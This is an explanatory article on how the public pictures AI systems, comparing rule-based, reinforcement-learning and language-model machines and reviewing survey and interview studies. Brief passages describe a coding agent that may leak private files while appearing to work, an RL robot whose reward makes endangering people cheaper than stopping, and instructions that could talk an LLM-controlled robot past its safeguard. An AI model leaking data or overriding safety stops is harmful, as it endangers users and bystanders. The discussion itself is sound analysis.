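# Public mental models of AI systems and their effect on debates about AI risk

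## Mental models and three kinds of system called AI

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. People have mental models of thermostats and cars, and since chatbots came into everyday use, many have formed one of artificial intelligence (AI). Most people with an opinion about the risks of AI, whether accidents, misuse or machines that escape human control, have never built an AI system, so they reason from whatever mental model they have.

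The word "AI" can refer to technologies that work in very different ways, such as a chatbot built on a language model, a controller trained by trial and error to steer a machine, and a robot that follows rules written by an engineer. Someone who pictures one of these while talking about another may expect the wrong abilities and worry about the wrong failures. How often this happens, and whether it changes what people want governments to do, are open questions.

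### Mental models and folk theories

Researchers who study how people use computers borrowed the idea of a mental model from cognitive psychology. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe it as a representation that people build by interacting with a system, starting from what they already know and expect. A mental model need not be correct. Datta and Dickerson (2023), in *Who's Thinking?*, give the example of a pedestrian who believes that pressing the button at a crosswalk brings the walk signal sooner. In many cities the button does nothing, but the belief survives because the signal eventually changes after the pedestrian presses it.

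A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a technology works, usually one that many people share. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) identified two by interviewing Michigan residents about their thermostats. In the "feedback" theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold that temperature steady. In the "valve" theory, the dial works like a tap or a gas pedal, and turning it further makes the furnace put out more heat. Engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially right and the valve theory as wrong, since the furnace runs at one constant rate. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but his evidence was limited to 12 informants, a survey of 38 houses in Wales and a questionnaire given to 43 college students.

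The valve theory is wrong, but it served its holders rather well. Someone who thinks of the dial as a valve correctly concludes that a lower setting at night burns less fuel. One informant's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, wrongly concluded that turning the heat down saved nothing, because the furnace would have to warm the whole house up again in the morning. He was right about the thermostat, but he lacked a theory of how a warm house loses heat. A false model can therefore give better predictions than a true but partial one. Likewise, a person's mistake about how AI works does not by itself show that their conclusion about its risks is wrong.

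Kempton contrasted folk theories with the "institutionalized" theories that specialists take from scientific literature and experiments. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses "folk" to describe the manner of explaining rather than the speaker's sophistication, so a researcher can hold both a technical account and a folk theory of the same system. This usage fits AI better, because specialists as well as journalists repeat slogans like "glorified autocomplete".

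Sanchez and colleagues complain that researchers often treat "mental model" and "folk theory" as interchangeable, and that they draw out people's models by such different means (interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests, drawings) that the results are hard to compare. It helps to use "mental model" for what one person has in mind and "folk theory" for an explanation that can pass from one person to another. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (2026) points out that studies of folk theories focus more on what a theory implies about users' perceptions than on whether it is true. Such a study can show what people believe about a chatbot without showing whether they have confused it with something else.

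Accounts also differ on how easily these beliefs change. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), which applies the idea to drivers of semi-autonomous cars, describes people as continually revising their folk theories while they use a system. But Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, stress that mental models are often hard to change, even when people know of evidence against them. One of Kempton's informants, a well-educated man named Bill, showed both tendencies. He held the valve theory, but he remembered his parents' furnace going on and off by itself at night. To explain this, he supposed that some thermostats were more sophisticated, and he kept the valve theory for the rest. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had probably gone back to using his thermostat as before.

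### Knowing how to use a system and knowing why it works

A person with a functional, or shallow, model of a system knows how to use it. Someone with a structural, or deep, model also understands how and why the system behaves as it does. Drivers mostly have functional models of their cars, which are enough until the car fails to start.

In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested whether ordinary users could quickly acquire a structural model and whether it helped them. They recruited 62 people, only one of whom reported any familiarity with computer science, to use an internet radio service that chose songs by machine learning. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson in operating the service. Half had another 15 minutes on how the program worked internally, such as how it judged two artists to be similar. The participants answered comprehension questions that day and again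 on the fifth day, after using the service at home.

The group with the extra lesson scored higher both times. Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so several days of use did not, on average, teach people how the recommender worked. The participants whose understanding improved most were also significantly more likely to get the radio to play what they wanted. The study covered one music service, with a human teacher and users aged 18 to 35, so its numbers may not apply to chatbots. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that people who use chatbots daily will come to understand them through use alone.

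With newer systems, a gap in structural knowledge can do harm before the user notices anything wrong. Sanchez and colleagues describe a programmer using a coding agent, an AI program that reads and edits files on the programmer's computer. The project's .gitignore file lists the files that version-control software should leave out, and the programmer assumes that the agent cannot read them. If it can, it may send passwords or private data to an outside company while appearing to work perfectly.

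### One word for many machines

In *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the word "AI" to "vehicle" in an imagined world where people have no other word for cars, buses, bikes and spacecraft (reprinted in Spike, 2024, *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*). People there argue furiously over whether vehicles harm the environment, without realising that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, newspapers report that vehicles have become faster, and people ring their dealers to ask when the faster models will arrive. Fraud flourishes because buyers don't know what to believe.

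Narayanan and Kapoor use the comparison to separate generative AI, which produces text and images, from predictive AI, such as the software banks use to assess loan applicants. Debates about machines that act require a different division, into classical autonomy, reinforcement learning controllers and large language models. This list is incomplete, since it leaves out the bank's software, and statutes use their own definitions. But these three kinds of system differ in where their behaviour comes from. One task can illustrate the difference: a warehouse robot carrying goods down an aisle must stop when a person steps in front of it.

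### Classical autonomy

Classical autonomy refers to machines that act without an operator by following rules, plans and control equations written by engineers. The simplest of these machines follow a rule with a condition. Kempton's thermostat, for example, switches the furnace on if the room is colder than the setting.

Where an on-off rule is too crude, engineers use a feedback law, of which the standard short form is

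u = −Ke

Here e is the error, which Stanford's course slides *Feedback control systems* define as the actual value minus the desired one. K, the gain, is a number that the engineer chooses (or a table of numbers, if the machine must correct several quantities at once), and u is the correction sent to the motor or heater. The minus sign makes the correction oppose the error. A car on cruise control that is going 5 km/h too fast has an error of +5, so u is negative and the throttle closes a little. The computer repeats the measurement and calculation many times a second, using no training data.

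Makers of warehouse robots combine a rule with a controlled stop. *Field switching and Personnel detection*, a manual page from the mobile robot maker MiR, describes how laser scanners watch a zone around the robot called the protective field. When the scanners detect an obstacle wider than about 70 mm in this field, the robot stops and stays still until the field has been clear for at least two seconds. The robot switches to larger fields as it drives faster.

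The feedback law explains the larger fields. Suppose the robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second when a person steps into the field. The desired speed becomes zero, so the error is 1.5 metres per second. With K = 2 per second, the robot starts to slow at 3 metres per second squared and brakes more gently as its speed falls. While slowing down, it travels a distance equal to its starting speed divided by K, or 0.75 metres. From 2 metres per second, it would travel 1 metre. These figures are invented and real brakes don't follow the law exactly, but in any such design a faster robot needs more room.

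An engineer can trace this stop to a particular rule and sensor, and can list many of its failures in advance. MiR's *General safety precautions* lists many of them. The robot may drive over people's feet, because the protective fields do not account for them. It may run into a ladder with someone standing on it. It cannot reliably detect glass walls, stairs leading down, or objects above or below the height of the scanner. The robot mutes its protective fields near docking stations and can hit a bystander there.

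Safety shoes, bollards in front of the stairs, and tape on the floor around the docks are equally concrete remedies. MiR tells customers not to rely for safety on "forbidden zones" drawn on the robot's digital map, because a robot whose position estimate is wrong can drive into one. A safety function that uses such a scanner can reach at most performance level d, on an international scale from a to e, according to *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle*, by the scanner manufacturer SICK.

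### Reinforcement learning controllers

In reinforcement learning (RL), engineers define a score, called the reward, rather than specifying the behaviour directly. A training program then adjusts the system towards actions that increase the reward. An RL controller is a system trained this way to choose actions in a game, a simulator or a machine.

The thing that training adjusts is the policy, written π(a | s): the probability of taking action a in situation s. In a modern controller the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as θ. Training searches for weights that raise the expected total reward,

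J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive moments and E means the average over everything that might happen. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The training program runs the robot through thousands of simulated trips. After each batch it shifts the weights so that actions followed by high totals become more probable and actions followed by low totals become less so.

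Suppose an engineer gives the warehouse robot 10 points for each delivery and subtracts 1 point per second and 100 points for hitting a person. The program contains no instruction to stop for people. If the robot learns to stop, it is because policies that made it stop earned more points.

With these numbers, the robot might not learn to stop. If waiting for someone to clear the aisle takes five seconds, the robot loses 5 points. If driving on carries a 2% chance of a collision, the expected loss is 2% of 100, or 2 points, so training will favour driving on. This calculation ignores discounting, which hardly matters over a few seconds. The engineer would have to set the collision penalty above 250 points to make stopping the better choice, and a very large penalty can produce a robot that hardly moves at all when people are nearby.

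Even with a well-chosen reward, the policy can also fail in situations that the simulator left out. If the people in the simulator always walk upright, the policy may do something quite unsuitable when a real worker kneels to pick up a box. The engineer then adds kneeling workers to the simulator and trains the policy again. Because retraining changes weights that affect many situations, the engineer also has to retest behaviour that was satisfactory before.

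The term "reward" misleads many newcomers. Reward is a number in the training program, and the method doesn't require the robot to feel or want it. After training, engineers commonly freeze the weights and install the policy without the reward calculation. The warehouse robot then only turns sensor readings into actions.

### Large language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The pieces are called tokens, and each may be a word, part of a word or some other string. Given the text so far, the network returns a probability for every possible next token:

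p(xₜ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁)

This is the probability of token t, given all the tokens before it. During the first stage, pretraining, the training program gives the network a stretch of existing text and penalises it more heavily the less probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is usually −log p, where p is that probability, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 1% gives about 4.6. The program adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty over a vast collection of text. As early as 2023, Liao and Vaughan put the size of such collections at hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

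Software produces text by using the probabilities to pick a token, adding it to the text and running the network again. It can either always pick the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, the same question can get different answers.

Most products use a fine-tuned version of the pretrained network. Developers train it first on examples of instructions with good responses, and then often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward. Lin stresses that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it does not work like a detachable filter. A chatbot is this fine-tuned model inside a product that may add stored memories, search and other tools. The weights stay fixed while people use the chatbot, so what it appears to remember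 comes from the text in the model's input or from separate storage.

An LLM alone could decide whether a robot stops for a person, though few engineers would design a robot this way. Camera software would describe each scene in a sentence, such as "a person is standing two metres ahead". A program would put that sentence after a fixed instruction to stop for people and ask the LLM for the next command. The LLM's command to stop would then result from the instruction, its fine-tuning, and the many passages in its training text where stopping for people is expected.

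If the model gives "stop" a probability of 98%, "slow" 1.5% and "continue" 0.5%, software that always picks the most likely command will stop the robot. Software that picks at random according to those probabilities will tell it to continue about once in 200 decisions. The camera software may also omit the person from its sentence, or an instruction about an urgent delivery may conflict with the instruction to stop.

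The engineer can reword the instructions, fine-tune the model on the cases it failed, change how the software picks commands, or add a separate check that blocks dangerous ones. Only the separate check is like fixing a rule. After any of the other changes, the engineer has to test many scenes and wordings because, as Liao and Vaughan observe, even a model's creators cannot fully anticipate its capabilities before they see its behaviour on a given input.

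| | Classical autonomy | RL controller | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core formula | A rule, or u = −Ke | Choose θ to raise J(θ), the expected total reward | p(next token given the text so far) |
| What engineers supply | Rules, equations, gains | A reward and a place to practise | Text, example answers, preferences, instructions |
| Why the robot stops | The scanner detects something in the protective field | Stopping earned more reward in training | "Stop" is a probable continuation of the instructions and the scene |
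| A typical failure | A foot or a glass wall that the scanner misses | A reward that makes driving on cheaper, or a situation absent from training | A faulty scene description, conflicting instructions, an unlucky draw |
| Usual correction | Change the rule, the sensor or the building | Change the reward or the simulator and retrain | Reword, fine-tune, or add an outside check |

### Where the borders have blurred

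These are types of mechanism, and a single product in 2026 can contain all of them. The comparison with vehicles fits less well here, because a bicycle does not contain a truck.

Developers now also train LLMs with reinforcement learning. In RLHF, the "situation" is the text so far, the "action" is the next token and the reward is a score for the answer, so the language model's p is also a policy π in the sense used for the robot. Developers also reward models for results that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests. After this kind of training, the probability of a token reflects which outputs earned reward as well as what a human writer would probably have put next.

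LLMs can also act when they are run in a loop as agents. In each round, software carries out the model's outputs as actions, such as searching, editing a file or sending a command to another program, and adds the results to the text for the next round. Lin notes that such a loop can work as a decision-making controller even though each call to the model is still next-token prediction. The actions can also be physical. The uses Liao and Vaughan listed for an LLM connected to tools already included controlling a robot and getting feedback from it.

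The sentence "it only predicts the next word" is hard to mark right or wrong. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) calls an explanation sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. Without the "only", next-word prediction is a sound description of each step an LLM agent takes. But it leaves out the fine-tuning, the tools and the loop, which a person would need to know about to predict that the agent might delete a file. In the paper's study of 17 people using a music recommender, completeness helped participants' understanding more than soundness did.

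A lay person who treats the three kinds of system as one may therefore be partly right. Someone who thinks that chatbots learn from rewards, as game-playing programs do, is right about one stage of their training and wrong only in thinking that the chatbot collects points during the conversation. Someone who thinks that an AI company writes rules for its chatbot is right about many of the filters around the network, though not about the network's weights.

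The same goes for the fear that someone could talk a warehouse robot into running a person over. If the robot stops by MiR's rule, words can't keep it from stopping, because the scanner responds only to objects. If its only safeguard is an LLM that reads instructions, the fear is reasonable. A robot may well have an LLM agent to choose its errands, an RL controller to drive its wheels and a laser scanner to stop it. Whether the fear is reasonable then depends on whether the scanner can override the other two.

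## What surveys show about how people think AI works

Surveys show fairly well how people picture chatbots. When Americans hear "AI", they now think of chatbots more often than anything else, and many believe chatbots look up stored answers. Surveys provide much less evidence on whether people confuse chatbots with trained controllers or rule-following machines, because pollsters rarely ask how more than one kind of system works.

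### What the word "AI" brings to mind

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults to name the first type of AI that came to mind. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% named chatbots and another 6% named generative AI or LLMs. Robots and science fiction made up 8% of responses, and images and videos made up 7%. Fewer than 0.5% of people named driverless cars, and fewer than 0.5% named AI agents.

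People's first association with AI suggests what they have in mind when a pollster asks about "AI" without saying which kind. When 63% of the same sample said that AI was advancing too quickly, more of them were probably thinking of chatbots than of machines that move, such as robots or driverless cars. But a first association shows only what is most prominent, and someone who thinks of ChatGPT first may also know that driverless cars use AI.

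Familiarity with AI grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025 (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel W173*, 2025; 5,023 respondents) and was 48% in February 2026. Until 2026, Pew introduced this question by describing AI as designed to learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, so it gave people a simple mental model of AI before asking how much they had heard about it.

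Use has grown as well. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of adults use chatbots, while 33% had ever used one in August 2024, and that 44% use ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier. Such figures depend on the wording of the question. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) had already reported that 52% of American adults were using LLMs in March 2025.

Before ChatGPT, in July 2019, Kelley, Yang and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), deliberately leaving "AI" undefined. Asked to describe AI in their own words, people often wrote of computers or robots that think independently, learn or do human tasks. A Nigerian respondent wrote "Extremely calculative robot". A Canadian described programming computers to learn from "lots of different examples", which is close to an engineer's explanation of machine learning.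 Elsewhere in the survey, a Brazilian mentioned the Boeing 737 Max, "aircraft that made decisions on their own". The flight-control software involved in that aircraft's two crashes followed rules written by engineers, so this respondent was using "AI" to refer to rule-based automation.

Kelley and colleagues quote these descriptions without counting how many people gave each kind, but they did count answers to a question about what emotions the phrase "artificial intelligence" called up. In response, 24% of respondents mentioned the future, advanced technology, robots or science fiction, ranging from 19% in the United States and Nigeria to 38% in South Korea. About 40% said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, and only 13% from using products that contain it. The online panels represented people with internet access better than whole populations, especially in Brazil,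 India and Nigeria.

### Telling AI from automation and robotics

Someone who describes AI as a robot may still know that the two words mean different things. The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this in 2018 with 2,000 American adults. They randomly assigned each person one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which of ten technologies used it. The technologies included Google Search, Netflix recommendations, driverless cars and industrial robots.

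For each technology, Zhang and Dafoe calculated an F-statistic, which compares the variation between the four groups with the variation within them. If the term made no difference, F would be close to 1. Because they ran ten tests, they used a stricter threshold than usual, a p-value below 0.005. With a sample of this size, that requires an F above about 4.3.

The term made a clearly detectable difference for nine of the ten technologies. F was 55.7 for industrial robots, 37.3 for Google Search, 33.7 for film and book recommendations, 9.7 for drones without a human controller and 9.1 for driverless cars. The exception was social robots that can interact with humans, where F was 1.05.

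If everyone had treated the four terms as synonyms, F would have stayed near 1 for all ten technologies. It did not, so the public had not merged these categories completely. But the differences were modest. By a rough conversion of the F-statistics, the term accounted for about 8% of the variation in answers for industrial robots, 5% for Google Search and just over 1% for driverless cars and drones. Apart from social robots, the term mattered least for driverless cars and drones, which often come up in arguments about safety.

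An F-test does not show which term got more ticks for a given technology, or whether the ticks were correct. Correctness would be hard to define here, since machine learning is a branch of AI and a driverless car could reasonably count under all four terms. Some answers also reflect haste, since people in the "robotics" group who rushed through the survey were less likely to tick the items containing the word "robots".

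The experiment tested vocabulary, and a person can know that "robotics" suits a factory arm without knowing whether written rules or training guides the arm. Although respondents told the terms apart, replacing "AI" with "robots" in the same survey did not detectably change support for careful management.

### What a chatbot does with a question

A more recent poll asked people directly how chatbots work. In August 2025, Tavern Research and the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, gave multiple-choice questions to 2,301 American adults (margin of error 3.2 percentage points). They made the data public, and the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) independently analyzes it.

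Most respondents knew what chatbots are for, but far fewer could say what a chatbot is doing when it responds. About 86% said that chatbots write text and answer questions, and only 5% thought that they control robots.

| Answer chosen | Share | What is true in it |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Many chatbots search the web or a set of documents before answering |
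| It guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% | This describes each step by which the model produces text |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Some products replace certain answers with a fixed message |
| A human in the background writes each answer | 6% | People wrote some of the example answers used in training |

The four shares add up to 100%, so they include people who had no idea. If those people picked evenly from the four answers, they made up at most 24% of the sample, because only 6% chose the hidden human. Without that 24%, the database answer would still lead by 39% to 22%. But people may have ruled out the hidden human and guessed among the other three. In the most extreme case, 63% of the sample were guessing and only 24% actually believed in the database. The database answer leads in either case, but the share of people who really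 believe it could be well below 45%.

Regular users of AI did no better than everyone else: 27% chose word prediction and 44% the database. About 30% of the sample used chatbots at least sometimes, and a group of that size has a margin of error of nearly six points, so the survey could have missed a small advantage but not a large one. Kulesza and colleagues found much the same, on average, among users of their music recommender. AI users were also slightly less likely than non-users to know that "hallucination" means an AI system making things up (49% against 52%), though that gap is too small to mean much.

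The database answer is wrong for an LLM on its own, which has weights and no table of stored answers. Such a model can reproduce famous passages word for word, but Lin notes that most of its output recombines patterns from many sources. A chatbot with web search, however, does look things up. When someone asks it who won yesterday's election, the software searches the web and adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from that. Lin reports that adding retrieved text improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 33% to 49% on a test called FreshQA. A person who thinks AI looks up its answers would rightly expect such a chatbot to do better on recent events.

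The word "exact" is the mistake. The model still composes the answer one token at a time, so it may misreport the page it has just retrieved. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may write something plausible anyway, whereas a database with no matching record returns nothing. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, a chatbot's citations referred to court decisions that did not exist. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database would expect out-of-date or missing answers, but would have no reason to expect invented ones.

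The answer the pollsters counted as correct is incomplete, and a well-informed person might object to the word "guessing". It would be clearer to ask separately where the information comes from and how the chatbot writes its sentences.

People have good reasons to associate chatbots with search, because for many of them a chatbot's answer now appears where a search engine's answer used to be. Among chatbot users in Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 86% used the tools to look for information. In the same survey, 60% of all adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* found that 65% come across them at least sometimes.

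*How do people think AI works?* warns that people who believe chatbots look up answers in a database will trust them too much. That is plausible, but the poll's questions about mechanism do not test it, and other evidence makes it doubtful as a general rule. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans' trust in AI remained low even as they used it more. If nearly half the public believes that chatbots look up exact answers, many of them must distrust those answers anyway. They may suspect that the database is wrong or that the company filled it with bad information.

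### What people compare AI to

Open-ended questions avoid suggesting answers to respondents. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans on the crowdsourcing site Prolific for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like … because …". They recruited about 1,000 people a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with four months missing, and collected 11,790 usable metaphors. They sorted these into 20 groups using clustering software and their own judgement.

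The largest groups in the answers Cheng and colleagues collected were tools such as calculators (10%), brains (10%), search engines (9%), assistants (8%) and robots (8%). Search engines and libraries together made up 14%, far less than the 45% who chose the database in the Searchlight poll. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Cheng and colleagues asked about AI in general and some lookup pictures, such as one person's account of a computer that pulls up data by matching key words, were counted in other groups. Still, the gap suggests that many people will accept the database picture when they see it on a list but would not have come up with it themselves.

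A closed question can show which of several statements people find most plausible, and it works well for comparing groups or years if the wording stays the same. It cannot show whether anyone held the idea before reading it, and it misses any idea the pollster did not list. One of Cheng and colleagues' respondents compared AI to teaching a dog tricks, where "you show it how to do something and reward it". That is a fair description of reinforcement learning, but the Searchlight questions included no answer like it.

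Metaphors are also hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues asked respondents how AI works and told them that accuracy did not matter, but many described what AI is like to use. For example, people who call AI a genie are describing having their wishes granted, which reveals very little about how they think it works.

The monthly samples let Cheng and colleagues follow how the metaphors changed. To measure how human-like they were, the researchers had a language model fill in a blank. In a sentence such as "AI is a teacher", the software hides "AI" and compares how probable the model finds "he" or "she" in its place with how probable it finds "it":

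A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

The researchers counted a metaphor as anthropomorphic if it scored above zero, which means that a human pronoun fits it better. By this measure, anthropomorphism rose by 34% over the period. Warmth, measured by how close each metaphor was in meaning to friendly or unfriendly words, rose by 41%, while competence, measured in a similar way, fell by 8%. Metaphors of teachers, friends, assistants and robots became more common, while those of computers, search engines and mirrors became less common.

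The increase could have happened without more people believing in a machine with a human mind. "Teacher" gets a high score because teachers are people, even if the respondent only meant that a chatbot is good at explaining things. As people got used to chatbots, they may have moved from describing how they worked to describing what they used them for. The fall in competence would fit this explanation, since someone who has used a chatbot for months has seen it make mistakes. One respondent compared AI to a personal assistant who can be "prone to making mistakes".

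### Attributing consciousness to chatbots

Some surveys ask directly whether chatbots have experiences, and the results vary widely with the question. The psychologist Clara Colombatto and the neuroscientist Steve Fleming surveyed 300 US residents and reported in 2024 that a majority thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT had conscious experience. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to rate that possibility higher.

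*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) reports that more than 90% of participants believed AI could be conscious in some way. The researchers asked 123 people, nearly all under 50, to rate how likely it was that AI could experience subjective consciousness, from 1 ("completely unlikely") to 5. Eleven chose 1. The paper counts everyone else as believing that AI could be conscious, including anyone who chose 2 because they thought it very improbable.

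*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) used a stricter question. The researchers defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering, and asked whether any existing AI was sentient. Respondents could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". In 2023, about one in five US adults said yes. The samples and dates of these studies differ, but much of the gap between one in five and nine in ten probably comes from the answer options. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels anything would count as attributing consciousness on a rating scale, but would probably answer "no" or "not sure" to this question.

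A survey respondent who says a chatbot is conscious may be convinced of it, may be toying with the idea, or may be speaking as people do of a car that "doesn't want to start". *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that people in different states of mind can use identical words, and that researchers have not yet studied this variety systematically. The products encourage such talk. Rainie found that 65% of LLM users had held spoken conversations with one, and Lin argues that interfaces that answer in the first person strengthen the impression of a single mind with stable beliefs and feelings.

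These results are weaker evidence of how people think AI works than they seem, because whether a system has experiences is a separate question from how it produces its output. A person could believe that a chatbot is conscious whether they think it predicts words or follows a programmer's rules. Believing that a chatbot is conscious is therefore not a sign that someone has mistaken one kind of AI for another.

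### Testing for confusion between the three kinds

Another question in the Searchlight poll, about how AI systems learn to write, comes closest to measuring this mistake. Of the respondents, 39% chose the best answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33% said that "programmers wrote down rules for how to write" and 23% said that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. The last answer is partly right, since it resembles one stage of fine-tuning. The answer about rules applies a description of classical autonomy to an LLM. Older people were more likely to choose the answer about rules, and Gen Z respondents were the most likely to choose the best answer.

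Up to a third of American adults think of a chatbot as a rule-following machine. They may assume that all software, including the program that beat the world champion at Go, follows instructions written by programmers, as most of the software they grew up with did. In that case, they are applying one model to all software, not confusing a chatbot with a robot or a thermostat. Correcting that model would take a different explanation from the one needed by someone who knows that these systems work differently but mixes up which is which.

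A survey would have to ask each respondent about several systems to tell these people apart. It might describe a chatbot, a program that has learned to play a video game, and a warehouse robot that stops when its scanner detects a person. For each one, it would ask whether the behaviour comes from rules that engineers wrote, practice with rewards, or patterns in a large body of text. Someone who answers "rules" all three times has one model for all software. Someone who says that the chatbot follows written rules and the robot learned from text has confused the two.

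None of the surveys described here does this. Zhang and Dafoe covered ten technologies but asked only which terms applied to them. The Searchlight poll asked about mechanism, but only for AI that writes. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes a quiz question on how LLMs generate text, with a good set of rival answers (predicting words, copying text, using search engines or following strict rules). But the researchers put it only to participants who had just received an explanation of how LLMs work, to check whether the explanation had succeeded.

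A good test would also ask for predictions, such as whether a clever argument could persuade the warehouse robot to drive on. People often choose an answer about how a machine works but never use it when predicting what the machine will do, and they bring those predictions to arguments about risk.

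## What interviews and focus groups show about users' explanations of chatbots

Interviewers can ask what people conclude from their explanation of a chatbot, whereas a multiple-choice question records only which explanation they pick. Two of the people interviewed by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, thought that using Google's chatbot Gemini was the same as using Google, but they came to opposite conclusions about giving it their payment details because they had different opinions of the company. One said she probably wouldn't worry much about it, because she knew Google, while the other would not share the details because of Google's history of privacy problems.

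Researchers often ask participants to draw the system as well as explain it. A drawing has to show where a message goes and who handles it, so it can reveal gaps in understanding that a fluent answer hides. One-to-one sessions suit this better than focus groups, where everyone can end up adopting one confident person's explanation. But they take time, so the samples are small. If eight of 19 interviewees give the same explanation, that shows some people reason this way, but it can't tell us whether 42% of the public does.

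### How a chatbot makes a reply

For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 18 users of ChatGPT and one user of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in July and August 2023. The participants talked through some of their own chatbot conversations, then drew how they thought the chatbot turned their words into a reply and what the company did with those words afterwards.

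Four people had what the researchers call the "magic" model, in which a message goes in, a reply comes out, and the part in between is a mystery. One of them, who used ChatGPT daily and had also used three rival chatbots, called the chatbot a black box and said she had never thought about it before.

Eight people saw ChatGPT as a "super searcher" that looks for keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. One of them imagined rules that matched keywords to the database, and another assumed that humans helped to produce the answers. Respondents to the Searchlight poll had to choose between the database, the script and the hidden human, but the interviews suggest that some people combine two of these explanations.

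Six participants, all with a technical background, thought of the chatbot as a "stochastic parrot", a single trained model that produces the reply word by word, with an element of chance. Three other participants with a technical background described magic or a super searcher instead. Zhang and colleagues did not assign the remaining participant to any of the three mental models.

### What happens to the user's words

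The same participants disagreed about what the company did with their messages. Eight thought it used them as a "quality indicator", to judge whether a reply had been satisfactory. Ten thought their messages became training data and could shape later replies. Technical background made almost no difference, since half of each group had one.

This matters for privacy because an LLM can memorise parts of its training text and reproduce them for someone else. One woman with the quality-indicator model could not see how her zip code could affect a future reply. Only three of the 19 interviewees raised the risk of memorisation before the interviewers did, and all three thought of their messages as training data. One of them had typed a classmate's name into a program while using a coding assistant, which filled in the classmate's school ID number. He gave ChatGPT his unpublished paper only a few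 sentences at a time.

A mistaken model could still lead people to a sensible precaution. One participant believed that ChatGPT found its answers by searching a knowledge base, and that users' conversations became part of it. Although she misunderstood the mechanism, she was right that her words might reach strangers, much as people who held the valve theory Kempton described were right to turn the heat down at night.

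Another participant had conflicting expectations of ChatGPT. She thought it was learning only from her, so she hesitated to share her account in case other people's questions spoiled its training. Yet she also worried that it would pass her short stories on to other users.

When the interviewers explained the risk of memorisation to the other 16 participants, only four became more concerned. Many of the rest said they had not shared anything sensitive. One said that nobody could tell whether a leaked detail about her was true.

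### The chatbot, the company and the add-ons

Wang and colleagues studied a more complicated product, chatbots that pass requests to other services. They asked 21 people in the United States to start booking a New York hotel with invented personal details, once through Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service, and once through ChatGPT, which used an add-on from the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew where they thought their information had gone. The researchers found four mental models, which they named after the chatbot's role in each.

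| Role of the chatbot | Held about Gemini | Held about ChatGPT | Where the information goes | What this means for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | 4 | 0 | To the chatbot, which consults its parent company and completes the booking | Trust in Google does not extend to Gemini |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | Through the chatbot to the company, which deals with the hotel service | Trust in Google extends to Gemini, though they are separate |
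| Representation | 4 | 0 | To the company, because the chatbot and the company are one | Opinions of Google apply equally to Gemini |
| Agent | 9 | 21 | From the chatbot straight to the hotel service or Expedia | The company does not enter into it |

("Agent" here means a go-between, not an LLM agent.)

All 21 participants left OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT, out of their accounts of the booking, and someone who leaves out OpenAI has no reason to wonder what it does with the conversation. Everyone included Expedia, probably because its logo appeared on the screen. Wang and colleagues consider all four mental models incomplete or inaccurate.

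Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, and only five had them about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to people's simpler and more consistent model of ChatGPT. But nine participants saw both chatbots as agents, and eight of them worried about privacy with Gemini while only three did with ChatGPT. These nine had the same model of both chatbots, so something else probably caused the difference.

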